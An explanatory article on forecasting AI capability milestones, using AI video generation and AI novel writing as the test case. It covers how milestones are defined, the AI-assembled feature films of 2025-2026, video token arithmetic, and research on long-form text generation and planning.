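# Forecasting which AI capabilities arrive first, with video generation and book writing as the test case

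## What does it mean for one capability to arrive before another?

Capability forecasting means predicting which tasks artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. Forecasters poll researchers, run prediction markets (sites where traders bet on future events) and extend past trends in test scores or computing power. Many of their questions are about a single date, such as the year a machine will prove a publishable theorem. Others are about order, such as whether machines will write hit songs before they fold laundry. A forecaster can sometimes be fairly sure of the order with little idea of either date, because a general speed-up or slowdown in AI tends to move both dates together.

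Whether AI produces videos or books first depends on the standard set for each. Text-to-video systems have made ten-second clips for years. A feature film takes more work, but *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film with an AI-generated image in every frame, reached Los Angeles cinemas in December 2026, and about 31 people worked on it, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) rated a studio-quality film from a single typed request highly improbable by early 2028. Standards for books vary as widely. If any published book credited to a program counts, AI met the standard in 1984, when a publisher brought out a collection of odd prose credited to a program called Racter. Combining a loose standard for books with a strict one for films therefore puts books first, and swapping the standards gives the opposite result.

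### Four choices that define a milestone

A capability milestone is a stated task that an AI system either can or cannot yet do to a stated standard. For a creative work, the standard has to specify how long the work must be, how good it must be and who judges that, how much people may contribute, and what it may cost.

Even length, which looks easy to specify, varies between forecasts about AI-generated films. The essayist Scott Alexander posted a heavily traded question on the prediction market Manifold, *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full*…, about high-quality films made from a single prompt. He gave a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars as an example but set no minimum length. FutureSearch assumed at least 90 minutes when it forecast the same question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix, Hulu, Disney+*…,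 a crowd forecast that closed in 2023, required only 20 minutes.

Alexander asked for a film of more or less big-budget studio quality. A companion question, *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality*…, lowered the bar to *The Room*, a famously terrible film. It required only a minimally coherent plot and a film that wasn't too painful to sit through. The bar plainly matters. Traders gave the low-quality film a 68% chance in September 2024 and the high-quality one 26% in April 2026, though some of the gap may be a change of opinion about AI video over those nineteen months.

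*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has the best-known wording for books. The survey asked AI researchers when a machine could write "a novel or short story" good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. A story of a few pages could satisfy that, so the question sets a very high bar for quality but almost none for length. None of the survey's 39 tasks was making a film from text. The nearest was making a realistic video of an existing scene from a new angle, so the survey cannot be used to compare video generation with book writing directly.

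People argue most about how much human work is allowed. The RAND question allowed human-shot footage as input to the generator, but excluded a film with an AI script and ordinary actors and cameras. On Manifold, one trader asked whether a film would count if a coding assistant wrote the script, called separate video models and edited the result. Another proposed a useful test that allows any amount of human work beforehand but almost none per film. Any combination of models counts, even one connected by hand, as long as one person could use it to make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or 1,000 films with 20,000 seconds.

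Without such a rule, several films can each claim to be first. Dikenga Films' *AI-Generated Feature Films Have Arrived* (2026) presented *Brainstare*, which has generated pictures, voices and music but a human screenplay. A week earlier, EIN Presswire's *The World's First Photorealistic AI Feature Film Arrives February 10, 2026* (2026) claimed a first for *Deep Frame*, which used professional voice actors. Both are press releases, and each uses a standard that suits its own film.

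People tend to forget that whether a capability has arrived can depend on its cost. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as machines doing every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", but their best-seller item sets no limit on cost. A system that used fifty million dollars of computing to write one best-selling novel would meet the best-seller item but would not count towards high-level machine intelligence.

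### Levels A to D

Four levels cover most of what people mean when they ask about video or books.

| Level | Video | Books |
|---|---|---|
| A: a short piece | A clip of between ten seconds and a minute | A short story or chapter of up to a few thousand words |
| B: a full-length work that people assemble from generated parts | A film of 75 minutes or more; a team chooses, orders and edits the generated shots | A novel of 40,000 words or more; people plan it, choose among drafts and edit the chapters together |
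| C: a full-length work from one request | A film of the same length from a few typed sentences, with no human selection or editing; an ordinary viewer can follow it to the end | A novel of the same length on the same terms; an ordinary reader can follow it to the end |
| D: a level C work that named judges rate as professional | Working critics, say, who do not know how the film came about | Publishers' editors, say, who do not know who or what wrote the novel |

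The exact lengths are conventions, and the levels set no limit on cost, so a forecaster who cares about price must add one. The order within a column follows almost entirely from the definitions, so the uncertainty is about the order between columns. Every level D work is also a level C work, and nobody needs a team to assemble a film once a single request produces it.

Four levels of video and four of books make sixteen possible comparisons, but only four of them compare the same level. The other twelve are easy to make by mistake. Someone who points to *Gods Don't Give Gifts* and then asks where the great AI novel is has compared video at level B with books at level D, which makes video almost certain to come first. Even comparisons at the same level are imperfect. A film needs a script, so making a good film involves part of the difficulty of writing a good book.

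### Feasible, demonstrated, accepted

Even with the level fixed, "arrive" can refer to three different dates.

Grace and colleagues told their respondents that a task is feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any laboratory would. The date when a task becomes feasible comes closest to what people mean by capability, but nobody can observe it. If a laboratory could build a novel-writing system but doesn't, it leaves no evidence that it could.

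*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when somebody would publicly achieve a milestone. The survey used this demonstrated date because outsiders can check it. A 2016 survey had instead asked researchers for the feasible date, which makes the two sets of forecasts harder to compare. A milestone must be feasible before anyone can demonstrate it, so if the 2019 forecast for demonstration is earlier than the 2016 forecast for feasibility, researchers must have become more optimistic. If it is later, they may simply expect a delay between feasibility and public demonstration.

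The accepted date is when a market or an institution treats the result as it would a person's work. Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022), a question on a public forecasting site, concerns such a date, since the film has to top a popular streaming service's chart. In October 2025 the median forecast was June 2029, and the middle half of the distribution ran from January 2027 to July 2038. Much of that spread may have little to do with video models, because a chart position also depends on marketing, what else comes out that week and whether audiences mind that the film is AI-generated.

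The three dates are easy to confuse. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reviewed how an earlier round of the researcher survey had turned out and warned that it is "hard and subjective" to say when AI first achieved something. Yet his table lists the book milestone as a novel that "becomes" a best-seller, while the survey had asked for one good enough to become a best-seller. A novel that good could still sell few copies, and a bad one could sell well because an AI wrote it. The poker milestone, by contrast, was judged on ability. It required AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and three judges agreed that the program Pluribus had met it in 2019 by beating top professionals, although it never won the tournament. Grace and colleagues told their survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" but thought some might have answered about adoption anyway.

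Which capability arrives first can depend on which date a forecaster uses. Suppose a level D novel becomes feasible in January 2027 and a level D film in June. The film laboratory demonstrates its system in July because films make good publicity, while the laboratory that could generate novels is busy selling programming tools and demonstrates nothing until October. A generated novel then reaches a best-seller list in 2028, but union contracts keep generated films out of cinemas until 2030. Books come first by the feasible and accepted dates, and films come first by the demonstrated date. Forecasters with identical beliefs about the technology could therefore give different answers.

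Acceptance usually comes last, but not always. An author who passes off a machine-written novel as her own may get a publishing contract long before anyone demonstrates that a machine can write a novel.

### The AI effect

Whether people accept that a capability has arrived also depends on what they are willing to count, which changes as machines improve. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Chess is the usual example. People long took strong chess as evidence of thought, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the result to brute-force calculation.

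Alexander forecast the same reaction to creative work. In 2018 he wrote that if AI could generate images and stories on request, everyone would agree that this was "totally different from real art or storytelling". Five years later, in *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023*, he gave his AI predictions an A. He graded himself without a poll to support the result, and "everyone" is surely too strong, but the objection that generated pictures are not real art is now familiar.

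People sometimes drop a test in good faith after a machine passes it. They cared about chess as a stand-in for general reasoning, and Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superb chess without general reasoning, so it was sensible to stop using chess as a test of it. Deep Blue still reached the milestone "beats the world champion" in 1997.

Forecasting suffers when people rewrite the milestone itself. For example, a team releases a generated feature film, and critics reply that real film generation means producing a film from one request, which moves the milestone from level B to level C. Once somebody manages that, critics say the film has to be good, which moves the milestone to level D. Each revision makes the arrival date later, but the delays are uneven because nobody bothers to tighten the standard for something machines still cannot do. The standard for whichever ability arrives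 first is therefore revised first, which can reverse the order in hindsight without any change in what machines can do.

Institutions can put a milestone out of reach. CBS News reported that the Motion Picture Academy ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for the animated Oscar under rules that define animation as a human craft. If a forecaster had picked that award as the accepted date, no improvement in the images could now meet the milestone. Film publicists, by contrast, loosen the standard until their own film is the first. Forecasters can guard against both problems by writing down the level, the kind of date and the judge beforehand, and then sticking to them.

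### How text models and video models work

Text and video systems usually build their output in different ways, and following the evidence on either takes a few technical terms.

A token is the unit of data a model processes, such as a piece of a word or a small patch of an image or video. English text averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. The context window is the number of tokens a model can process at once. If a novel is longer than the window, the model writing the last chapter has no access to the first, unless a person or a program supplies a summary.

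A language model produces text one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "the detective opened the", it might give "door" a probability of 0.6 and "letter" 0.1. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data. A language model's loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word was "door", the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51; if it was "letter", the loss is about 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss over a huge body of text.

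Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with ten billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² calculations.

A diffusion model, the usual kind for images and video, learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes random noise into a real clip, and the model estimates the noise. The loss is typically the average squared error of that estimate, so it can't be compared with a language model's loss. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little from the whole clip at each of many steps, guided by the written request.

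A language model can extend its text by adding another token, whereas a standard video diffusion model has to fix the clip's length at the start and process the whole clip at every denoising step. This difference reflects common practice, and researchers have also built diffusion models for text and video models that generate a clip piece by piece.

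## How far has AI video generation come, and what limits its length?

As of December 2026, the leading video models generate 15 to 30 seconds per request. Several teams have released AI-generated films of more than 90 minutes, but people had to generate thousands of clips, throw most of them away and edit the rest together. That puts video at level B, and reaching level C is hard partly because of how the models process a clip.

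### From five silent seconds to thirty with dialogue

In autumn 2022 Meta and Google presented Make-A-Video and Imagen Video, research systems that turned a written description into a silent clip of about five seconds. Imagen Video produced 128 frames at 24 frames a second. Phenaki, which Google researchers presented the same autumn, traded picture quality for length. It could generate two minutes or more of video from a series of prompts, one for each stretch of a story, but the pictures were small and blurred.

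OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute. People and buildings mostly kept their shape as the camera moved, so level A had arrived by then. The version OpenAI released to the public that December made clips of up to 20 seconds, still without sound. In early 2025 the media analyst Shapiro pointed out in *How Far Will AI Video Go?* that nobody spoke in the best demonstration videos and that lip-syncing done with add-on tools was noticeable. A few months later Google's Veo 3 generated speech and sound effects along with the video.

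AI video models now generate sound as standard. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, launched Seedance 2.5 in July 2026. The model makes up to 30 seconds of video and audio in one pass, twice as much as its predecessor, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The reseller APIYI (2026) offers it at up to 1080p. FLUX 3 Video, from Black Forest Labs, is limited to 20 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available*. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) reported that Google's newest model reached general release on 5 November.

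| Model | Longest single clip | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | up to 1080p |
| FLUX 3 Video | 20 seconds | 720p or 1080p |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 seconds | 720p, with upscaling to 4K |

None of these matches the one-minute length that Sora reached in its 2024 preview. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can use far more computing on a few showpieces than on a product it sells by the second, but clip length is clearly a poor measure of progress. Shapiro already considered length almost solved in early 2025, because most shots in films and television last only a few seconds. The larger gains since then have been in users' control over the video. A user of Seedance 2.5 can supply 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips to set how the characters and sets look and sound. Google's model accepts follow-up requests to change a background or the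 lighting without regenerating the whole clip.

Simulated physics has improved less. Shapiro's private test was a video of a man breaking a rack of balls in a smoky pool hall, and no model at the time got it right. According to Mediasat, Google admits that its November model still struggles with fast sports action and complex physics. ByteDance admits similar problems with complicated motion and scenes in which several subjects interact.

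### How a current model makes a clip

The diffusion models described in the previous section remove noise from a whole clip at once. Doing that on raw pixels would take far too much computation, so most current models work on a compressed version of the video. Tencent's HunyuanVideo, whose design the company published in December 2024, is a typical example.

1. A separate network learns to squeeze video into a much smaller grid of numbers and to rebuild the video from that grid. HunyuanVideo's network shrinks the clip four times in time and eight times in both height and width.
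2. The model cuts the grid into patches of two by two cells. Each patch becomes one token and carries a label for its position in the frame and in time.
3. A transformer, the kind of network that also underlies most language models, does the denoising. It works on all the tokens together and takes some tens of steps.
4. The first network turns the cleaned grid back into pixels.

The important part of step 3 is an operation called attention. For each token, the transformer computes how relevant every other token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. A coat can stay the same red from the first second of the clip to the last because the calculation includes the tokens for both at once. Anything outside the clip has no influence unless a user supplies it again.

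### Six seconds of video or one novel

HunyuanVideo's compression factors can be used to estimate how many tokens a film would take. A 720p frame is 1,280 by 720 pixels. Dividing both sides by eight leaves a grid of 160 by 90, and grouping that into two-by-two patches leaves 80 by 45, or 3,600 tokens. Compressing 24 frames a second by a factor of four in time leaves six of these grids per second, or 6 × 3,600 = 21,600 tokens.

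| Work | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Novel of 100,000 words | about 130,000 |
| Clip of 15 seconds | 324,000 |
| Clip of 30 seconds | 648,000 |
| Film of 90 minutes | about 117 million |

Just over six seconds of video take as many tokens as the whole novel, and the film takes nearly 900 times as many as the novel. A leading language model can hold a million tokens in its context window, which is more than enough for a novel, but no video model comes close to holding a film.

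These numbers measure how much processing is needed and are a poor guide to difficulty. Most video tokens are nearly predictable from their neighbours, since a wall in one frame is usually still there in the next, whereas a novel has much less repetition. The totals also vary between models, because some compress video more than HunyuanVideo does and others less.

The computing needed for attention grows faster than a video's length. Every token interacts with every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. A 15-second clip has about 105 billion pairs, which the model processes in every layer at every denoising step. Doubling the clip to 30 seconds quadruples the pairs. A 90-minute film is 360 times as long as the 15-second clip, so generating it in one pass would take 360², or about 130,000, times as much attention computing. Generating it as 360 separate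 clips would take only 360 times as much. This difference explains why developers keep clips short, but clips generated separately have no access to one another.

A model learns long-range consistency by training on long videos, which takes more compute for the same reason. Long unbroken shots are also rare, because editors usually cut after a few seconds.

### Ways to make a longer video

The simplest remedy is extension, in which the user gives the model the end of one clip and asks for the next 30 seconds. Computation then grows only in proportion to the video's length. ByteDance says that repeated extension with Seedance 2.5 produces videos of several minutes with the same characters, settings and pace. However, small errors in one clip become part of the input to the next, so colours and faces can drift. The model also receives only the end of the previous clip, so a character who leaves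 in the first minute may look different when they return in the fourth.

Reference images keep details such as an actor's nose from changing between clips. If every request includes the same pictures of the actor and the room, each clip starts from the same description, however far apart the clips are in the film. But these pictures don't show changes that happen during the story, such as a torn sleeve or a half-empty glass. Someone has to remember to add a new reference image or an explicit instruction for each one.

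Other methods reduce computation. Developers can restrict attention so that a token interacts only with its neighbours in time and a few summaries of the rest. Computation then grows more slowly with length, but distant scenes are only loosely connected. Developers can also compress the video more, which loses some detail, or have the model generate a few widely spaced frames for the whole sequence and then fill in the gaps. Another option is to work at low resolution. A 360p draft has a quarter of the pixels of a 720p one, so it needs roughly a quarter of the tokens and a sixteenth of the token pairs. Google offers a version of this for single clips, letting users draft at 360p or 720p and upscale the takes worth keeping.

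It is hard to check how well any of this works over minutes. ByteDance's evidence is a set of clips it chose itself. VBench, a widely used set of automatic tests for video models, scores how consistent a subject looks by comparing image features between frames. A video in which nothing moves scores very well, so VBench measures the amount of motion separately. Comparing frames also can't show whether a character still wants the same thing an hour later. For full-length films, the independent evidence so far comes from audiences and critics.

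### The feature films of 2026

Five AI-generated feature films show what people can assemble from short clips. Most of the figures for team size, production time and cost come from the companies behind the films.

| Film | Length | Team and time | Claimed cost | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | 15 people, 14 days | $500,000 | prompts, choice of takes, direction |
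| *Dreams of Violets* | 75 minutes | two brothers, two months | $2,000 | script, direction, post-production |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | 110 minutes | 28 people, about four weeks | $2 million | the cast's faces and voices, under licence |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | 100 minutes | almost 100 people, two years | 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) | editing |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | 104 minutes | about 31 people, one year | – | script, voices, music, sound effects, editing |

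*Hell Grind* best shows the labour involved. Creative Bloq reported that the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations for 253 finished shots, or about 64 attempts per shot. Each generation lasted about 15 seconds, which makes some 67 hours of footage for 25 minutes of film. The directors wrote prompts of around 3,000 words, with instructions as basic as "no floating props". The finished shots average six seconds, well within what the models can do, so the team's difficulty was getting the right footage rather than longer clips. People turn an unreliable generator into a long work by selecting among many attempts.

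Higgsfield, which sells the platform the team used, says that $400,000 of the half million dollars went on computing and that a comparable conventional film would cost about $50 million. It has a strong incentive to make the difference look large. The 14-day figure is also somewhat doubtful. At the rate of the first 25 minutes, the whole film would have needed about 61,000 generations, or nearly 300 per person per day. That is barely possible if people run requests in batches, but the team first planned the material as a series, so some of the work may have been done before the 14 days began.

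The most striking claim is that *Dreams of Violets*, a docudrama about the repression of protests in Iran, cost $2,000. Fountain 0's *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), a press release, describes the film as close to a one-man production by Ash Koosha, who worked on it at night, with post-production by his brother Pooya. At the $0.07 a second that Google charged in November, $2,000 buys about eight hours of 720p footage, or six seconds for every second of the film, while *Hell Grind* used more than 160 seconds for every second. The Kooshas may have been far more efficient or less fussy, and they say they had their own software for refining the output of other companies' models. The $2,000 can hardly include a wage for Ash Koosha's two months of evening work. Fountain 0 also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it is selling the idea that its methods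 could bring the cost of a $200 million film close to zero.

*The Cully Hill Boys* is another Higgsfield production. Its cast of real people supplied photographs and voice recordings under contracts that covered payment and script approval, according to ASCII.jp (2026). About half of the budget went on computing. Higgsfield released the film on YouTube on 10 August and published the prompts and production logs, so outsiders can check more about this film than about the others. The filmmakers used several models, including Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance had launched only ten days before the film's release. Production took four weeks, so they must have had early access to Seedance 2.5 or used the other models for much of the work.

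The two films shown in ordinary cinemas took much longer to make. The Chinese studio Bona needed almost 100 people and two years for *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, and its team generated more than 1.2 million base images for the video tools, according to Xataka's *La primera película hecha con IA no participará en los Oscar*. AI also contributed to the script, according to ČT24's *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech je sci-fi*, while a human editor cut the film.

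Zack London, the director of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, told CBS News that a full team had worked 60-hour weeks for a year to make it. AI made only the pictures. El Imparcial's *Película creada con IA llegará al cine y buscará un Oscar* (2026) reports that, besides the writers, actors and musicians, the production employed Foley artists, who record footsteps and other everyday sounds. The film is also an anthology of four stories, which suits current models because most characters need to stay recognisable for much less than the full running time. Each story runs for about 26 minutes if the stories are of similar length.

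Reviewers of *Sanxingdui* on the Chinese site Douban praised its visuals and music but complained that characters' appearance changed, lips didn't match the speech and the story was disjointed, as City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences* reported. One compared it to short-drama thinking stretched to feature length. One would expect these faults in a film made of clips generated without access to each other. Some may reflect the limits of the models available in 2024 and 2025, when Bona must have begun the work.

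The box office is weaker evidence, because ticket sales evidently don't track the quality of the pictures. *Sanxingdui* took about 1.18 million yuan in its first four days, around 12% of its budget, and had roughly one viewer per screening on the opening day. But it had no stars and opened in a quiet period, and a cinema publicist suggested that people who watch AI animation free online hesitate to pay for it. AI generates 95% of China's short online films, according to a Fortune figure in Сега's *Първият китайски филм, създаден с ИИ, претърпя фиаско*. By contrast, *Niu Lai*, a crude handmade animation by a mother and son that cost less than 100,000 yuan, earned 64 million, largely because audiences liked the story of how the pair made it.

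### Which film was first?

At least eight productions have claimed some kind of first, and most of the claims depend on a qualifier.

The earliest candidate for the first fully AI-generated feature is *A Better Tomorrow: Cyber Border*, a Chinese animation made by a team of 30. Sud.ua's *У Китаї створили перший у світі анімаційний фільм повністю згенерований штучним інтелектом*, relaying Variety, reported that it premiered at the Shanghai film festival in June 2025 and called it the world's first feature made entirely with generative AI. *The Reunion Journey* followed in December 2025. MGR Online's *ภาพยนตร์แอนิเมชันที่สร้างด้วย AI ทั้งกระบวนการเรื่องแรกของจีน เข้าฉายแล้ว* described it as China's first cinema animation to use AI throughout production, and reported that it took about a year to make instead of the usual three to five. Ten months later, City News Service made almost the same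 claim about *Sanxingdui*. Both claims can be right only if the two outlets mean different things by full AI production.

*Brainstare* and *Deep Frame* followed in early 2026 with the claims described above. Higgsfield then showed *Hell Grind* at a side event near the Cannes Film Festival, as Creative Bloq pointed out, but headlines in May wrongly said it had premiered at the festival itself.

*Dreams of Violets* screened at a major festival, Tribeca, in New York on 10 June, and the festival's website lists it among the special events. Fountain 0 claims only that it is the first "live-action" AI feature at such a festival. That label is odd for a film made without a camera, but it excludes the Chinese animations. Higgsfield makes an even narrower claim for *The Cully Hill Boys*, that it is the first 110-minute AI feature with a real cast.

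CBS News called *Gods Don't Give Gifts* the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. That is true for the United States, but *Sanxingdui* had opened in China six weeks earlier, with more than 10,000 screenings in a day. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* began with a limited run in Los Angeles, and a wider American release follows on 22 January 2027.

AI video reached level B, which requires at least 75 minutes, between June 2025 and May 2026. *Hell Grind* exceeded that minimum by 20 minutes in May 2026. *Dreams of Violets* is borderline, since Tribeca lists it at 75 minutes and the review in TheWrap lists it at 74. If *Brainstare* is long enough, the date moves back to January 2026, and *Cyber Border* could move it back to June 2025.

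### The Academy's ruling

On 23 November the Academy published a record list of 38 contenders for best animated feature, which did not include *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The category's rules don't mention AI. They define animation as movement that gives characters or objects the illusion of life, and require that a human create this movement and that it appear in at least 75% of the running time. According to Xataka, the Academy has not publicly explained the omission, but ČT24, citing IndieWire, reported that the animation branch's executive committee decided that the film didn't meet the definition.

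The producer, Edward Saatchi, plans to appeal and to cite Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½*. The Academy rejected that film in October 2022 because its artists had drawn over a large amount of live-action footage. Within weeks, it reversed its decision after reviewing background material from the filmmakers, according to IndieWire's *Richard Linklater’s ‘Apollo 10 1/2’ Now Qualifies for Animation Oscar* (2022).

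The *Apollo 10½* precedent may not help much, because people drew that film's figures and the argument was about the filmed footage underneath. The rules were also worded differently then, requiring a "frame-by-frame technique". Saatchi may have a better argument under the current text, which, as ČT24 renders it, allows a human to create the movement by any means. The film qualifies if choosing references, writing prompts and rejecting dozens of takes is a means of creating movement, but not if the model creates the movement and the team merely orders it.

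Either way, the ruling is about authorship and doesn't show whether the film is good or whether video has reached level B. The film's makers have also entered it in the directing, adapted screenplay, visual effects and sound categories, where people did more of the work.

### A film from one request

Nobody has publicly demonstrated level C. All five feature films needed people to write, choose or edit, and the other long attempts fall well short of feature length. Neill Blomkamp, the director of *District 9*, used Seedance 2.0 for *Nightborne*, a 13-minute short (Kobsik, 2026, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*). In October 2026 Elon Musk released seven minutes of an *Odyssey* he had made with his company's Grok. The response was so bad that Сега expected no more of the film to appear. ByteDance's videos can run for several minutes, but a user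 still has to ask for each extension.

A laboratory could easily pay for the footage in a feature-length film. At Google's November rate, 90 minutes of 720p video costs about $380 if every clip is usable, and about $61,000 at *Hell Grind*'s rate of waste. The main obstacle is automating the rest of the work. A program would have to write a script, turn it into hundreds of consistent prompts, and then review tens of thousands of takes. The *Hell Grind* team did that review by eye, noticing when a scar had changed sides and picking the take where the actor's expression suited the scene.

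Shapiro argued in early 2025 that making a film from a single prompt depends more on language models, and on models that handle several kinds of data, than on video models. He doubted that such films would be watchable any time soon, "if ever". Video models have improved a great deal since, so his doubt may be out of date, but making such films still depends more on the other models.

Level D is further off still, and reviews of the assembled films give some idea how far. TheWrap found that *Dreams of Violets* drifts instead of following a traditional narrative. Owen Gleiberman of Variety judged it "mostly a bust" as a movie but something more as a showreel for AI, according to the film's Rotten Tomatoes page. Both critics knew how the Kooshas had made the film, which may have biased them for or against it. Fountain 0 says a prominent independent producer who watched it without knowing this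 called it beautiful, but the company doesn't name him.

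## How far has AI book writing come, and which of the two was first?

People have probably been assembling full-length novels from AI-generated text since 2023, about two years before the first AI-generated feature films. At least one self-published novel with a large share of AI text has sold more than 80,000 copies. It is less clear whether a program can turn a single request into a novel that an ordinary reader can follow to the end, because researchers have mostly tested first chapters and short excerpts.

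### Length is the easy part

A language model can keep adding tokens indefinitely, so generating enough text to fill a book is easy. National Novel Generation Month, an event for programmers that began in 2013, requires 50,000 words of generated text, which can be the word "meow" repeated 50,000 times.

Getting that much text from a chatbot in one response is harder. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on requests for documents of 5 to 500 sections, running each request five times. One task was a story in 100 sections. The paper's accuracy scores imply a target of 20,000 words, half the minimum length of a level B novel.

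| Model | Average words written | Average sections written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 21 |
| LongWriter-8B, trained for long output | 6,320 | 45 |

No model completed a request for more than 50 sections. Some stopped early and ended with a polite remark to the user, and others jumped from an early section to the last one.

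He and colleagues then changed how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, selects its tokens. Their method blocks the end-of-text token until the last section and raises the probability of the next heading once a section is long enough. The average story grew from 445 words to 15,651, while its quality score, assigned by another language model, stayed at about 87%. The small model could evidently write much more than it normally did. Other researchers attribute models' short outputs to a shortage of long examples in the data that developers use to turn a raw model into a chatbot.

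These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the word counts are weak evidence about current systems. Even a model that wrote only about 1,000 words per response could produce a 40,000-word novel, because a simple script can send the forty or so requests one after another.

### What makes a novel hard

A novel has to be consistent. If the detective's brother dies in chapter 2, he can't be alive in chapter 19. A current language model can fit the whole manuscript in its context window, but it may still fail to use a fact from 80,000 words earlier. Some of the most important facts, such as which characters believe something false, aren't stated in the text.

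A novel also has to withhold answers, and chatbot training may work against this. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train assistants to be honest, clear and helpful. Fiction needs characters who lie, unreliable narrators and information that arrives late. A model trained as an assistant tends to explain everyone's motives and settle conflicts too soon.

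The style of a long book can also become repetitive, because earlier chapters are part of the input for later ones. A pet phrase from chapter 1 can become more likely with every use, much as errors build up when someone keeps extending a video clip. Readers who would forgive the phrase in a short story will tire of it when a book repeats it dozens of times.

### Planning before writing

The usual remedy is to have the model write a plan and then expand it in stages. The idea is older than chatbots. In 2019 Yao and colleagues presented Plan-and-Write, which planned a five-sentence story as a handful of keywords and then wrote a sentence for each. For a novel, a typical procedure looks like this:

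1. From the user's request, the model writes a premise, a list of characters with their aims and secrets, the rules of the setting, and an ending.
2. It divides the story into chapters and notes what changes in each.
3. It divides each chapter into scenes and specifies who is present and whose viewpoint the scene follows.
4. It writes the scenes in order. Every request includes the plan, along with the text so far or a summary of it.
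5. It compares each finished chapter with the plan, then revises the chapter or updates the plan.

A plan puts facts that depend on each other close together. To plant a clue in chapter 3 for a revelation in chapter 30, the model needs only one line of the plan, not the unwritten chapter. But the plan can leave out details the book needs, and the prose can depart from the plan. The result is a level B novel if a person corrects the output along the way, and an attempt at level C if a program runs all five steps alone.

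### A model trained on 6,000 novels

Zierstek and colleagues at the company Pageshift Entertainment trained a model to write a plan and then the finished text from a request, all in one continuous output. This training requires plans paired with the novels written from them, but novelists rarely leave usable plans behind. The team therefore reconstructed plans from about 6,000 public-domain novels.

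A language model divided each chapter into scenes, summarised each scene in bullet points and scored it from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, such as action, dialogue and pacing. It combined the scene summaries into chapter summaries, then combined those into a description of the whole book that covered its story arcs, main characters, world rules and style. Finally, it wrote a request that a user might have typed to get that book.

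Training reversed the order, so each example begins with the invented request, continues with the plan and ends with the novelist's own text. Plans make up 39% of the tokens. The team started from a 14-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, from the French company Mistral, and chose a version without assistant training. The model therefore learned its prose from novels old enough to be out of copyright rather than from chatbot answers.

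To test it, the team wrote 360 requests, mostly for modern kinds of story. Of these, 240 asked for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction, which uses characters and settings from existing works. The writing-quality tests covered only the first chapter. Google's Gemma 4 model extracted features such as goals, obstacles and unanswered questions, and fixed rules determined whether the chapter passed each of seven tests. One test requires a character's goal to appear within the first four paragraphs and still drive the action in the fifth or later.

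| First-chapter test | Pageshift | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setup becomes a live problem | 34.4% | 18.9% | 22.8% | 43.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| The same goal stays active | 31.4% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 44.0% (Kimi K2.6) |
| A blocked goal triggers a response | 74.0% | 25.3% | 51.4% | 63.8% (Kimi K2.6) |
| A mystery remains unresolved | 32.3% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 15.9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
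| The initial situation is clear | 80.3% | 78.6% | 86.9% | 94.2% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| The viewpoint is under control | 88.5% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 93.1% (GLM-5.1) |
| The story needs the background it gives | 15.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 14.2% (Kimi K2.6) |

Zierstek and colleagues claim that their Pageshift model outperforms both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests but Opus 4.8 on only four. By the same standard, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a general-purpose model, outperforms Pageshift's model, which it beat on four of the seven tests.

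The mystery test gives the best support for the idea that assistant training makes models worse at writing fiction, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 left an important question open in fewer than 8% of their first chapters. But Pageshift designed the tests, used them on its own model, and relied on a language model for part of the testing. The tests also reward brisk openings, though many admired novels start slowly. The published results include no human-written chapters, so it's unclear whether 32% is a poor score.

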